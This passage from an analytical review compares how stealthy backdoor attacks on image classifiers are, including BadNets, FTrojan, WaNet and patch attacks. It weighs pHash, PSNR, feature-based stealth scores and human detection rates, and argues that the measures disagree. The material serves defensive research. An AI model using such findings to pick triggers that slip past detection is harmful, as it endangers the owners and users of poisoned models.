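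pHash is meant to recognise copies of a picture despite small distortions. The pHash project's *Design & Validation* suggests treating two pictures as the same if their hashes differ by no more than about 22 bits. The lowest score in the study, 71.0 for Narcissus test images on Tiny-ImageNet, corresponds to a difference of about 19 bits, so even the most heavily altered images would on average count as copies of their originals.

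One comparison that does include a frequency attack also finds that the measures disagree. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a network's features reveal about the picture and about the predicted label. Its stealth score is the average difference between the target class and the other classes at several points in training, so a lower score means a stealthier attack. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FTrojan had a PSNR above 40 dB but the worst score of six attacks, 0.550. BadNets had the best, 0.282.

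They conclude that BadNets blends well into the model. But its poisoned images form a distinct cluster in their own map of the features, and Tajalli and colleagues measured one of the higher silhouette scores for it. So two measures of what happens inside the network can give conflicting results for the same attack. The evidence on frequency attacks is thin because it comes from one attack and one score.

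### The missing human trial

Tajalli and colleagues did not show the images to people, and they acknowledge that input metrics only approximate human perception. This affects their main finding because input metrics can favour patches. DFBA and BadNets both use patches, yet they have the second- and fourth-smallest input footprints of the ten attacks. In *Hide and Seek*, people noticed patches about 90% of the time.

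In a rough calculation, ranking the ten attacks by their average input and parameter percentiles gives a correlation of about −0.75, which looks like a clear trade-off. Moving the three patch attacks (BadNets, DFBA and Adap-Patch) to the most visible end of the input ranking changes the correlation to about +0.06. This new order is only a guess, since *Hide and Seek* did not test DFBA or Adap-Patch, and people might also rank the other triggers differently.

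The measures disagree about WaNet and BppAttack regardless of how the patches rank. People found both attacks harder to notice than patches, but both have large parameter footprints and lost nearly all their effect when Xu, Koffas and colleagues pruned or fine-tuned the models.
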